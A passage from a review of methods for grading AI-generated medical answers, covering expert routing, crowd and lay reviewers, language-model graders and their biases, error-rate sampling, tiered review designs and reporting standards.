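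A second model then predicted difficulty from the wording. Its predictions correlated with measured difficulty at 0.55 for participants, 0.60 for interventions and 0.62 for outcomes, so they account for 30% to 38% of the variation in difficulty (the square of each correlation). That is enough to help choose cases for experts, but the model would still rate many difficult sentences as easy.

Difficulty correlated only weakly with agreement among the crowd workers (0.30 to 0.34), so agreement accounts for only 9% to 12% of the variation in difficulty. In many sentences, every worker missed words that the model had highlighted. Some of these highlights were mistakes by the model, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it is. But other sentences were difficult, and the workers agreed on them because none recognised the relevant words. An evaluator who sends only disputed cases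 to an expert would never send these difficult sentences.

Yang and colleagues compared the two signals more directly by training a system to find the same information in new abstracts. They gave less weight to sentences where they predicted either disagreement or difficulty. The table shows the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Sentences given less weight | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes |
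|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Those with predicted disagreement | 72.0 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Those with predicted difficulty | 74.7 | 68.8 | 69.2 |

Predicted difficulty was evidently the better guide to which crowd labels were unreliable.

The researchers then paid five people with advanced medical training $3,000 to relabel the interventions in two sets of 1,000 abstracts. One set contained the most difficult sentences, and the other was chosen at random. About 250 abstracts were in both sets. The next table shows how well the system found interventions after training on these labels and the crowd's labels for the remaining abstracts.

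| Abstracts the experts relabelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| 1,000 at random | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| 1,000 most difficult | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Both sets | 82.2 | 61.9 | 70.6 |

Sending the difficult abstracts to experts raised F1 by five points, compared with three for random ones. Most of the extra gain was in recall, the crowd's main weakness. Relabelling just the 600 most difficult abstracts brought F1 to 68.1, almost as high as relabelling 1,000 at random, so choosing by difficulty saved about 40% of the expert work. Having experts relabel the random set as well as the difficult one made little further difference.

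However, the difficult abstracts were useful only as a supplement to other training data. When the researchers trained the system on one expert-labelled set alone, the random set did slightly better than the difficult set (67.0 against 66.7). An evaluator who has no first-pass grades and can afford expert grades for only a small batch has little reason to choose the hardest answers.

These scores measure how well a system learned from the labels. An evaluator would most want to know how many of the crowd's mistakes the experts corrected, which the scores do not show.

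The type of task may also have helped. *Humans-in-the-loop* (Wallace, 2020), a set of lecture slides, describes Wallace's experiments with David Lowell and Zachary Lipton on choosing which texts people should label. In 75% of cases, at least one selection rule beat random choice, but a specific rule did so in only 60.9%. The difference matters because an evaluator has to pick a rule before seeing the results. Selection rules consistently beat random choice when people labelled individual words in a sentence, as in Yang and colleagues' task, but the gains were unreliable when people put whole texts into categories, which is closer to marking an answer as sound or faulty.

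### Savings when measuring quality

While Nguyen and Yang aimed to improve labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether selective checking could reduce the cost of measuring a model's average quality. They compared three ways of spending a budget: using only the expensive rater, giving every output the same chance of a check by that rater, and active checking, which gives an output a higher chance of that check when the cheap rater seems likely to be wrong.

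| Task | Cheap rater | Expensive rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbots' replies | Small language model | Ten votes by a larger model | Both kinds of checking saved money, with active checking slightly ahead |
| The same, with only the clearest and least clear comparisons | Small language model | Ten votes by a larger model | Active checking had a larger lead |
| Judging answers against a source document | Language model | People | Both saved money, with active checking slightly ahead |
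| Classifying images | The classifier's own confidence | People | Both saved money about equally |
| Judging summaries in several languages | Language model | People | Both saved little |

Active checking saved the most on the chatbot comparisons. It needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed to estimate, with a typical error of five percentage points, how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. But both raters were language models, and the researchers had trained the small one to predict the larger one's votes. A student who has never studied pharmacology is unlikely to predict a physician's grades as well.

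Active checking has an advantage only if the cheap rater makes more mistakes on some outputs than on others and the evaluator can tell which ones. On the image and document tasks, the cheap rater's own confidence did not identify these outputs well. When the researchers replaced that confidence with the rater's actual error on each item, which no evaluator could know in advance, active checking often did much better. On the summaries, the cheap rater was not very good, and even knowing exactly where it went wrong produced only small savings.

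Giving every output an equal chance of being checked is a sensible fallback when nobody can identify the risky ones. The results for the summaries don't support Angelopoulos and colleagues' conclusion that this simple method "always provides a substantial improvement" in their experiments.

### Starting without expert grades

The formula for optimal checking requires an estimate of how often the cheap rater is wrong, and the evaluator needs some expensive grades to make one. For the chatbots, Angelopoulos and colleagues first based this estimate on comparisons between other models. They also ran a test without that earlier data, in which they had the expensive rater judge the first 200 outputs. Selective checking after that still improved accuracy, but by less.

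Two hundred grades are a lot for a small evaluation. With yes-or-no grades, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator who would accept a standard error of five points could stop at 200 grades and would save nothing by adding a first pass. In clinical work, at five minutes per answer and 130 dollars an hour, 200 grades would cost about 2,200 dollars.

A test of 200 answers might also reveal little about how many faulty answers the first pass misses. If 10% of the answers are faulty, the test contains about 20 faulty ones. If a student flags ten of those 20, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

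An evaluator who tests successive versions of a model needs fewer new expert grades at the start, because they can use expert grades from the previous version to set the checking rates for the next. They still need some new expert grades, in case the new version makes different kinds of mistakes.

*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) considers a harder version of this problem, where cases arrive one at a time and the evaluator starts with neither confirmed answers nor any record of the experts' quality. It looks for methods that collect more labels for the most uncertain cases. Such a method could help an evaluator who hires physicians through a freelance site, but the paper deals with medical labels, not grades for prose.

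### From labels to clinical answers

None of these routing experiments used free-text clinical answers, and there are several reasons why their results might not carry over.

Words are a better guide to relevance than to correctness. An abstract about the wrong disease usually contains different words from a relevant one, so a simple classifier can learn to reject it. But a reply that allows eight tablets a day may differ by only one word from a reply that allows twelve. Borgohain and Mariathas tried and failed to predict physicians' disputes from the text of HealthBench conversations, which suggests that difficulty may also be harder to predict for clinical answers than for trial abstracts.

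Experts are also less dependable at grading answers than at screening citations. Nguyen and colleagues treated the expert as always right, and supported this with earlier research in which experts screening citations agreed 96% to 97% of the time. Physicians grading HealthBench replies disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. A routing rule that picks the hardest answers may pick those on which a single physician is least reliable. Herde and colleagues warn that a system which chooses cases before considering who will judge them may select some that no available reviewer can judge well. For example, grading an answer about a rare drug interaction may require a pharmacist, and sending it to a general practitioner could replace one wrong grade with another.

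These experiments did not test clinical risk as a signal for sending cases to experts. Nguyen and colleagues weighted a missed study ten times as heavily as a false alarm, but they weighted all missed studies equally. In a set of medical answers, an error about a child's dose may matter far more than an error about how long a cold lasts. Sending every answer that mentions a dose to an expert makes sense, but the experiments do not show how many serious errors this would catch or how many sound answers the expert would have to read.

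Cecil and Freedman's study used real clinical prose and gives some idea of how the signals overlap. Many passages went to their medical experts only because an automated grader had flagged them, so a rule based on the human reviewers' flags or disagreements would have left those passages out. But the study did not compare routing rules at the same cost.

An evaluator could make that comparison by replaying the grading, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Several students would grade a batch of answers, marking their doubts and any answer that gives a dose. Physicians would then grade the whole batch without seeing the students' marks, looking up doses and guidelines where necessary. The evaluator could then calculate how many serious errors each rule, and random selection, would have found with 50, 100 or 200 expert checks. The physicians would have to read every answer once, but the same grades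 could test any number of rules. If only 2% of answers contained a serious error, a batch of 500 would have about ten, too few to tell the better rules from the worse ones. The evaluator would then need a larger batch or some planted errors.

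## Comparisons of automated graders with human reviewers

A language model could do the first pass instead of a student, for much less money. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had several models grade chatbots' answers about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. GPT-4 took 1.7 seconds per answer on average and cost 0.8 cents. A student who earns 18 dollars an hour and spends five minutes on each answer costs 1.50 dollars per answer, about 180 times as much.

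The price of an automated grader matters because a first pass by people can cost more than it saves, as in the earlier example of measuring an error rate. A model's training also covers far more medicine than a lay reviewer knows.

The main worry is that an automated grader may have the same knowledge gaps as the model it grades. Two models trained on much the same text may accept the same false claim about a drug. Graders may also favour answers in their own style and be weak in some specialties. According to *CQA-Eval*, earlier research found that models agreed with experts much less on answers about dietetics and mental health than on clinical answers in general.

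### Ranking systems and catching a dangerous answer

A grader can be good at determining which of two models is better but bad at identifying individual answers that could hurt someone.

Suppose 5% of one model's answers and 10% of another's are faulty. A grader that catches 60% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag 12.5% of the first model's answers and 15% of the second's. With enough answers, it will rank the models correctly while missing 40% of the faulty answers.

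This works only if the grader catches errors and wrongly flags sound answers at the same rates for both models. If it is biased toward the second model's style, it might catch only 50% of that model's errors and wrongly flag only 6% of its sound answers. It would then flag 10.4% of the second model's answers, and that model would appear better despite being worse.

Zhao and colleagues tested both tasks on the same material. Three specialists scored answers to 25 questions for accuracy, and GPT-4's answers scored highest. The researchers gave the graders GPT-4's answers as references and compared the six other models. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's rankings of those models had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 1 with the specialists' ranking. Six models make 15 pairs, so 0.87 means that one pair was ordered differently from the specialists' ranking.

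The same graders were much less reliable at sorting single answers into accurate and inaccurate. When they had the reference answers, their verdicts correlated with the specialists' at only about 0.5. If half the answers were inaccurate and a grader flagged half, that correlation would mean it missed a quarter of the inaccurate ones. Some answers that GPT-4 wrongly passed were well organised but contained important mistakes, such as how a disease is inherited.

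An automated grader can also give the same answer different scores. GPT-4o graded one answer about hereditary risk 50 times. It gave full marks, as the specialists had, in 52% of runs, but the lowest score in 34%. Most scores were stable, so grading an answer several times might be an easy way to find doubtful cases for an expert to review.

### Students and similarity scores

The largest of these ranking studies used a simpler kind of automated score. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each system also received an excerpt of clinical notes. Twenty-six medical students graded the 2,800 answers, with three students independently grading each one. A physician had first reviewed each student's grades for five answers and corrected obvious mistakes,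 but let differences of opinion stand.

The students' agreement was low on whether an answer addressed the question (kappa 0.35), used the notes properly (0.22) and drew on sound medical knowledge (0.16).

The researchers graded answers automatically with formulas that measure how similar an answer is to a reference text. They did not use a language model as a judge. The best formula for ranking systems on whether they answered the question was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. With a clinician's answer as the reference, its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 or 0.52 with the students' ranking, depending on how the researchers combined the students' grades. At 0.56, the two rankings would put about 78% of the 378 pairs of systems in the same order and about 80 pairs in the opposite order, so the abstract's statement that the rankings "closely matched"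 is generous.

The choice of reference text mattered a lot. When the researchers compared answers with the notes, SARI, a measure of word overlap, had a tau of about −0.4 on the same criterion. Systems often did badly because they rephrased the notes without answering the patient. But SARI was the best guide to whether a system had used the notes, with a tau of 0.55 to 0.66.

Ranking the systems also required few human grades. When students graded whether the systems answered the question, the ranking based on one student's grade per answer was nearly the same as the ranking based on all three students' grades (tau 0.96), partly because the single grade was one of the three.

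Relying on one student to find errors would be much riskier. The students reported incorrect or contradictory medical knowledge 319 times, but a majority did so for only 40 answers. So on at least 199 answers, only one of the three students reported such an error. No physician settled these cases, so the lone student may have been right or wrong. Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend automated scores for comparing systems and expert review for ambiguous or risky answers.

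### A jury of models

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged their scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' scores, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The 2026 version in Nature Medicine, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, reports the same two figures.

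These correlations come from only 56 texts, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury's correlation was lower than the clinicians' on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) but higher on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore's correlation on those answers was slightly higher than the jury's, at 0.67.

The comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's average score with the average of at least two clinicians, but compared clinicians with each other individually, which normally gives lower agreement. The combined score can also hide a dangerous answer, because one that scores 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity still averages 3.7.

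### Agreement on individual answers

Philipp and colleagues had nine models grade short answers to German medical flashcards as correct or incorrect. The models and the physicians could all see the official answer. On 200 questions that ten physicians also graded, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. A typical physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the small Gemma 3 4B reached 0.327. The best jury of five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

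*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades with those of medical experts on 743 answers to open-ended exam questions and found a kappa of 0.649. The experts accepted 220 answers and the grader accepted 270. These figures imply that the grader accepted about 85% of the answers the experts accepted and rejected about 84% of those they rejected.

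The grader's sensitivity was much higher than the hypothetical student's 60%, though its specificity was somewhat lower. But the grader had the official answer, and most of the answers it graded were wrong, as in the German study. That task is easier than finding one false sentence in a long and otherwise sound reply.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether replies meet criteria written by physicians. OpenAI reports that this grader had a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because physicians gave that verdict 77% of the time. Two physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so one physician measured against another would score about 0.68. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

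A grader can also catch nearly all bad answers by flagging too many acceptable ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to find answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. Measured against the majority judgment of three physicians, it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%. The physicians reviewed only 72 responses in the set designed to measure sensitivity, so the true sensitivity could be lower.

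If 50 of 1,000 answers were faulty, such a grader would flag all 50 and about 428 sound ones. An expert who read only the flagged answers would save about half the work, but nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Afrasyab's results also show why such a grader can't measure how common errors are. A new prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano but by only 13.1 according to Claude Sonnet 5, although both graders agreed that the new prompt was better.

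The table shows what each comparison tested and what the grader had to work from.

| Study | Grader | Basis for grading | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o and four open models | Reference answers, or none | Ranking and single answers |
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | BERTScore and other similarity measures | Clinicians' answers, or clinical notes | Ranking |
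| Bedi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B | Rubric, with reference answers where needed | Scores for single texts |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash and eight others | Official answers | Single answers |
| Lasik and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Official answers | Single answers |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Physicians' criteria | Single criteria |
| Afrasyab | GPT-5.4-nano | Definition of an unsafe answer | Single answers |

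### Graders that rarely admit doubt

Philipp and colleagues let their graders abstain, but seven of the nine models did so in at most about 0.5% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two closest to the physicians, never abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

The two smallest models abstained more often, on 4% and 6% of answers, but their abstentions had little relation to difficulty. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have led to more abstentions. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a case is clear because an automated grader gives a definite verdict.

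### Favouring familiar answers

Five of Philipp's graders had also answered the questions. Four of them rated their own answers as correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers by another model from their own family.

Some of this may be general leniency, because a grader that passes too many answers from every model will also pass too many of its own. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma 3 gave answers by its predecessor, Gemma 2, an average of 3.80 out of 5, compared with the specialists' 2.95, but it overrated the other models too. General leniency leaves a ranking mostly intact, but favouritism can reverse it, so it is sensible to use a grader from a different family than any of the models under test.

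### Errors that model graders overlook

Models from different families can still share weaknesses. Lasik and colleagues examined 74 cases in which one human expert disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A senior physician excluded three cases with outdated official answers and looked for patterns in the rest.

Fourteen answers contained the expected information but added something unnecessary that was wrong or badly worded. All seven models had passed these answers, but the human expert rejected them all. The models seem to have graded mainly on whether an answer matched the official one. A reply about flu that gives the right paracetamol dose but then recommends leftover antibiotics has the same kind of fault, and a bigger jury of models might well pass it too.

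The models were sometimes too strict for the same reason. In 20 other cases, the answer fit a reasonable reading of the question but did not match the official answer. The human reviewer accepted 19 of these, while the models rejected them. The researchers suggest clearer grading instructions, such as a rule about errors in extra content. They selected these cases because graders disagreed, so the counts do not show how often model graders make such mistakes.

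Findings on how well model graders detect omissions appear to conflict. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites a study of clinical notes in which model graders noticed added or altered content but were near chance on omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites another in which a medical model agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether content was missing. These results could both be right, because a grader that never reports an omission will still agree with the annotators on every answer they consider complete.

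A grader's performance on one criterion is a poor guide to its performance on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model graders with clinicians. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining graders into a jury helped only a little.

In Ghafouri's own experiment, automated graders did much better when they had something to check against. The experiment used AI agents that order tests and drugs through medical records, rather than free-text answers. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in copies of correct runs and had six open-weight models grade both versions. When the models saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. When given the agent's actions and the data from the records, they flagged only about 7% of the correct runs and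 most of the faulty ones.

MedGemma, a medically trained model, did worse than Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, and was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Together, the graders and a program that applied fixed rules to the full record caught 97% of the planted faults. A similar program might extract the tablet strength and dosing interval from prose answers and calculate the daily dose of paracetamol.

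### Replacing the student or adding a model

The most useful comparison would have lay reviewers and a model grade the same answers, then check both against experts' verdicts. Existing studies make only part of this comparison. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5-mini and one non-expert agreed on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers to questions about medical images, but no clinician checked their verdicts. Each question also had a known correct answer, so grading took less medical knowledge than it would have without one.

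*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) compared a jury of three models with human experts. Panels of two specialists scored AI diagnoses of hospital patients in South Africa, and a separate expert panel rescored 30 of them. The jury agreed with the original panels more closely than the second human panel did. But the researchers had calibrated the jury to the original panels' scores, an advantage the second panel did not have.

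In Cecil and Freedman's study, which came closer to a real first pass, GPT-5 flagged many passages that the human reviewers had not. This and the Polish results suggest that a good model is a better choice than a lone lay reviewer for checking correctness, especially when it has a reference answer or a physician's criteria. Lay reviewers are still needed to judge whether patients can understand an answer and act on it.

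An evaluator who has the budget for both a model and a student reviewer could send an expert every answer that either one flags. If the model catches 84% of errors, the student catches 60%, and they miss errors independently, together they would catch about 94%. They would also wrongly flag about 24% of sound answers, compared with 15% for the model alone. The 94% is optimistic because both may well miss the same fluent errors, so the expert would still need to audit some answers that neither flagged.

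None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as graders. Those models should have more medical knowledge than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they will increasingly grade answers from equally strong models, whose remaining errors may be harder to spot. Evaluators should therefore test a new grader on errors made by current models before using it for the first pass.

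## Surveys and cases of how evaluators divide the work in practice

Most published evaluations have no first pass. A few clinicians, usually from one specialty, grade the answers themselves.

### Who grades, and how many answers

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded text written by language models. The studies appeared between 2023 and July 2025, and all but one tested ChatGPT. The table counts the panels by membership and size, leaving out three studies that did not fully describe their graders.

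| Panel | 1–2 graders | 3–5 graders | 6 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Only 12 of these 68 panels included non-clinicians, and the counts do not show whether the non-clinicians read the answers first or graded alongside the clinicians. A panel of mixed seniority can work without tiers. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, two infectious-disease physicians and three infectious-disease nurses each scored every answer, which gave five opinions per answer but saved no physician time.

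Clinicians also spent time on questions that patients could have answered. Of the 27 studies that graded whether the text was understandable, 20 used only clinicians. Only 18 of the 71 studies graded safety in any form, and one had a criterion for whether an answer gave suitable warnings. In most of these studies, an answer that left out the warning about cold remedies could have lost marks only under a broader heading such as completeness.

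In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and used them to develop QUEST, a set of guidelines for human grading.

| Use of the model | Median number of graders | Median number of texts graded |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting clinical decisions | 2 | 22 |
| Medical education and examinations | 3 | 50 |
| Educating patients | 4 | 48 |
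| Answering patients' questions | 3 | 50 |

Samples this small can easily miss serious errors. If a share p of answers contains serious errors, a random sample of n answers has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including none of them. With 50 answers and p at 5.8%, that chance is 5%, so an evaluator who finds no serious errors can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 6%, even if the graders miss nothing. With 22 answers, the evaluator can't confidently rule out a rate of about 13%.

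Tam and colleagues recommend evaluating at least 130 answers for clinical decisions and patients' questions, and 100 for other uses. They based these figures on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies, not on how rare a dangerous error might be. Even if 130 answers contained no errors, the true error rate could still be 2.3%.

### How often studies report agreement

Tam and colleagues found that only five of the 142 studies reported Cohen's kappa and three reported the intraclass correlation. Some studies may have used other measures, but reporting agreement between graders was not routine. Only 41 studies reported that graders did not know the source of the answers. Another 20 reported that graders did know, and most of the rest gave no information on this.

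More recent figures, for diabetes education, look better. Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, reviewed 24 studies. Ten reported a figure for agreement, five described only how graders reached a consensus, and nine did neither. Six reported fully hiding the source from graders, and three involved patients or the public. Diabetes education may not be typical, so the two reviews do not establish a trend.

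In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology*, two doctors graded each response and settled their differences in discussion with a third assessor. The researchers analysed the settled grades but also reported kappa for the original ones. Consensus grades alone don't show how often the graders differed, so the kappa helps readers judge how much the result depended on the discussions.

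In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, the intraclass correlation was 0.90 for the average of all five raters but only 0.65 for a single rater. The standard formula for adding raters gives about 0.79 for the average of two, so an evaluator who uses this rubric with one or two graders shouldn't expect 0.90.

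### Doctors checking 12,999 sentences

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) involved far more checking. Its authors all worked for Tortus AI, which develops software for writing clinical notes, so the paper is a developer's report on its own methods.

The team ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, and mostly had GPT-4 write the notes. They changed the prompt or the steps the model followed between experiments. The resulting 450 notes seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

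Fifty doctors labelled the notes after training and a test on the instructions. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript of the consultation and labelled unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They then checked whether the note contained each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript, and labelled anything missing as an omission. The software highlighted the closest matches. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

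When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. Two authors also reviewed all the labels. The paper does not report a separate check of sentences that both doctors had passed, so an error that neither noticed would probably have gone uncounted.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
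| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that a typical note was over three times as likely to contain a major omission as a major hallucination. The overall hallucination and omission rates obscure this because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of those in the much longer transcripts.

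The doctors earned £5 per note, so two readings of all 450 notes cost about £4,500, plus the senior clinicians' time. For each £5, a doctor read a note averaging 29 sentences and a transcript averaging 110.

### What low error rates mean for the number of checks

The notes contained one major hallucination for every 155 sentences. A random sample of 100 sentences would have a 52% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, an expert would need to read about 460 sentences, or about 16 notes. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 6,200 sentences, or more than 200 notes. If errors cluster in certain notes, an expert who reads whole notes would need to read even more.

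Each of the 18 experiments had only 25 notes, too few to compare rates of major hallucination. A revised prompt reduced major hallucinations from four to one, but if the two prompts were equally good, five errors would still split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. The same revision cut major omissions from 24 to 10. If omissions were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Because omissions were more common, a usable comparison of them takes far fewer notes.

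The paper also says that its best prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for notes written by people. Those rates come from an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per note. The revised prompt left ten major omissions in 25 notes but also 74 minor ones, or 3.4 omissions per note. That is only slightly below the earlier study's four, and different people counted the omissions. In the company's own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

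Some of this labelling might not need a doctor. A careful lay reader with the transcript could often tell whether the patient had mentioned a fever, although medical abbreviations and drug names would be harder to follow. Deciding whether a missing sentence could change treatment needs a clinician. Asgari and colleagues did not test dividing the work this way. They call large-scale human labelling expensive and unsustainable, and suggest that a language model screen first while clinicians inspect a sample.

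Combining expert and non-expert reviewers is still mostly a plan for the future. In health communication, too, expert grading remains the main method, according to the 2026 review *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*. The review lists combinations of expert review, user feedback and automated scores among the things researchers should explore.

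### Evaluations with some of the tiers

A few evaluations use part of a tiered design. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, graders scored 110 chatbot answers to 22 patient questions about vascular disease and care around surgery, and resolved their disagreements. An anaesthesiologist then graded all 25 answers to five of the questions, presumably those closest to that specialty. The specialist's grades matched the graders' final grades for 24 of the 25 answers, both on agreement with guidelines and on clinical risk.

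Because the specialist read every answer to those five questions, the check could reveal errors that the earlier graders had passed. But with one disagreement in 25, the true rate of disagreement could be from under 1% to nearly 20%. The check also provides little evidence about the other 85 answers, since the researchers chose the 25 by question and not at random.

The initial graders agreed on the clinical score for 108 of the 110 answers, but their kappa was only 0.49, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1, because nearly all the answers received the same score. Tam and colleagues recommend retraining graders and repeating the evaluation until they agree, for instance with a kappa of 0.7. Following that rule here would mean retraining graders over two disputed answers. When errors are rare, testing the graders on a separate set with more faulty answers would be more useful.

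Other studies used experts at different stages. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's study, a physician checked the students' grades only at the start, so the check doesn't show how accurate the students were later. Cecil and Freedman came closer to a full tiered design, since their medical experts ruled on passages from an earlier round.

### Two older systems

Medicine has long divided simpler reading tasks in this way. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, runs a website called Cochrane Crowd where volunteers who have completed a short training exercise read titles and abstracts to identify reports of randomised trials. If enough volunteers in a row agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, an experienced screener decides.

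The experienced screener checks only the records on which the volunteers disagree, and so never sees a trial that they all reject. To measure such mistakes, Cochrane compared the volunteers' decisions with those of experienced screeners on the same records, and reported that the volunteers found nearly all the trials. This result may not apply to clinical answers, because the wording of an answer is a less reliable sign of an error than the wording of a record is of a trial.

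Cervical smear laboratories face a problem more like finding rare errors in good answers. A technician examines slides of cells, most of them normal, and refers abnormal ones to a pathologist. Under US federal regulations, laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases passed as normal before they report the results. These must include cases from women at higher than average risk and randomly chosen cases, which can reveal mistakes where the laboratory does not expect them.

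Re-examining a random 10% of slides leaves most missed abnormalities undiscovered. British laboratories came to prefer rapid review, in which a second person looks briefly at every slide passed as normal. If technicians had missed 100 abnormal slides, fully re-examining a random 10% would find eight, assuming it caught 80% of the abnormalities it covered. A quick look at every slide would find 30, even if it caught only 30%. For clinical answers, a physician could skim everything the students passed, but skimming would mainly catch obvious mistakes, and a plausible wrong dose needs slower reading.

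The US rules also include a targeted check that evaluators could copy. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must recheck the same woman's normal slides from the previous five years. In the same way, a physician who finds the six-doses-a-day timetable in one flu reply could have someone search all the earlier answers for advice about paracetamol. This search could find repeated errors with little effort, but evaluators could not use it to estimate how many errors of other kinds remain.

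### What a report must state

Huo and colleagues (2025) consulted 531 people in a formal survey and held meetings of a 48-member expert panel to develop CHART, a 12-item reporting checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under the checklist, researchers should define what counts as a successful answer and describe how they graded it. They should also report the number and characteristics of the graders, say whether the graders knew which chatbot they were assessing, and explain the sample size.

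A hybrid evaluation needs more detail, because different people read different answers. Suppose the student in the invented example has graded 1,000 answers, flagging 125 and passing 875. A general practitioner then reads all the flagged answers and a random 100 of the others. A useful report would include these facts:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who graded what | One student read all 1,000 answers, and one general practitioner read 225 |
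| How the evaluator chose answers for the practitioner | All 125 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 875 passed ones |
| What the practitioner knew | Neither the student's verdict nor the name of the model |
| Errors among flagged answers | 30 of 125 |
| Errors among answers the student passed | 2 of 100 |
| Cost of grading | About 3,900 dollars, at five minutes per answer |

With the audit, a reader can estimate that the student missed about 18 errors (2% of 875) in addition to the 30 the practitioner confirmed, which makes the error rate 4.8%. Without the audit, a reader might conclude that the rate was 3%, because checking only flagged answers leaves out the errors the student missed. The 4.8% estimate is uncertain because two errors in 100 audited answers are compatible with about 2 to 62 missed errors. The overall rate could therefore be between 3.2% and 9.2%, even if the practitioner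 made no mistakes.

Evaluators should also report whether the practitioner looked up doses and guidelines, and how many answers a second expert graded independently. For those answers, they should give kappa and the number of agreements and disagreements for each verdict. They should give an audit's sample size even if it finds no errors. If the practitioner had read only 50 of the passed answers and found no errors, the student could still have missed about 50 errors.
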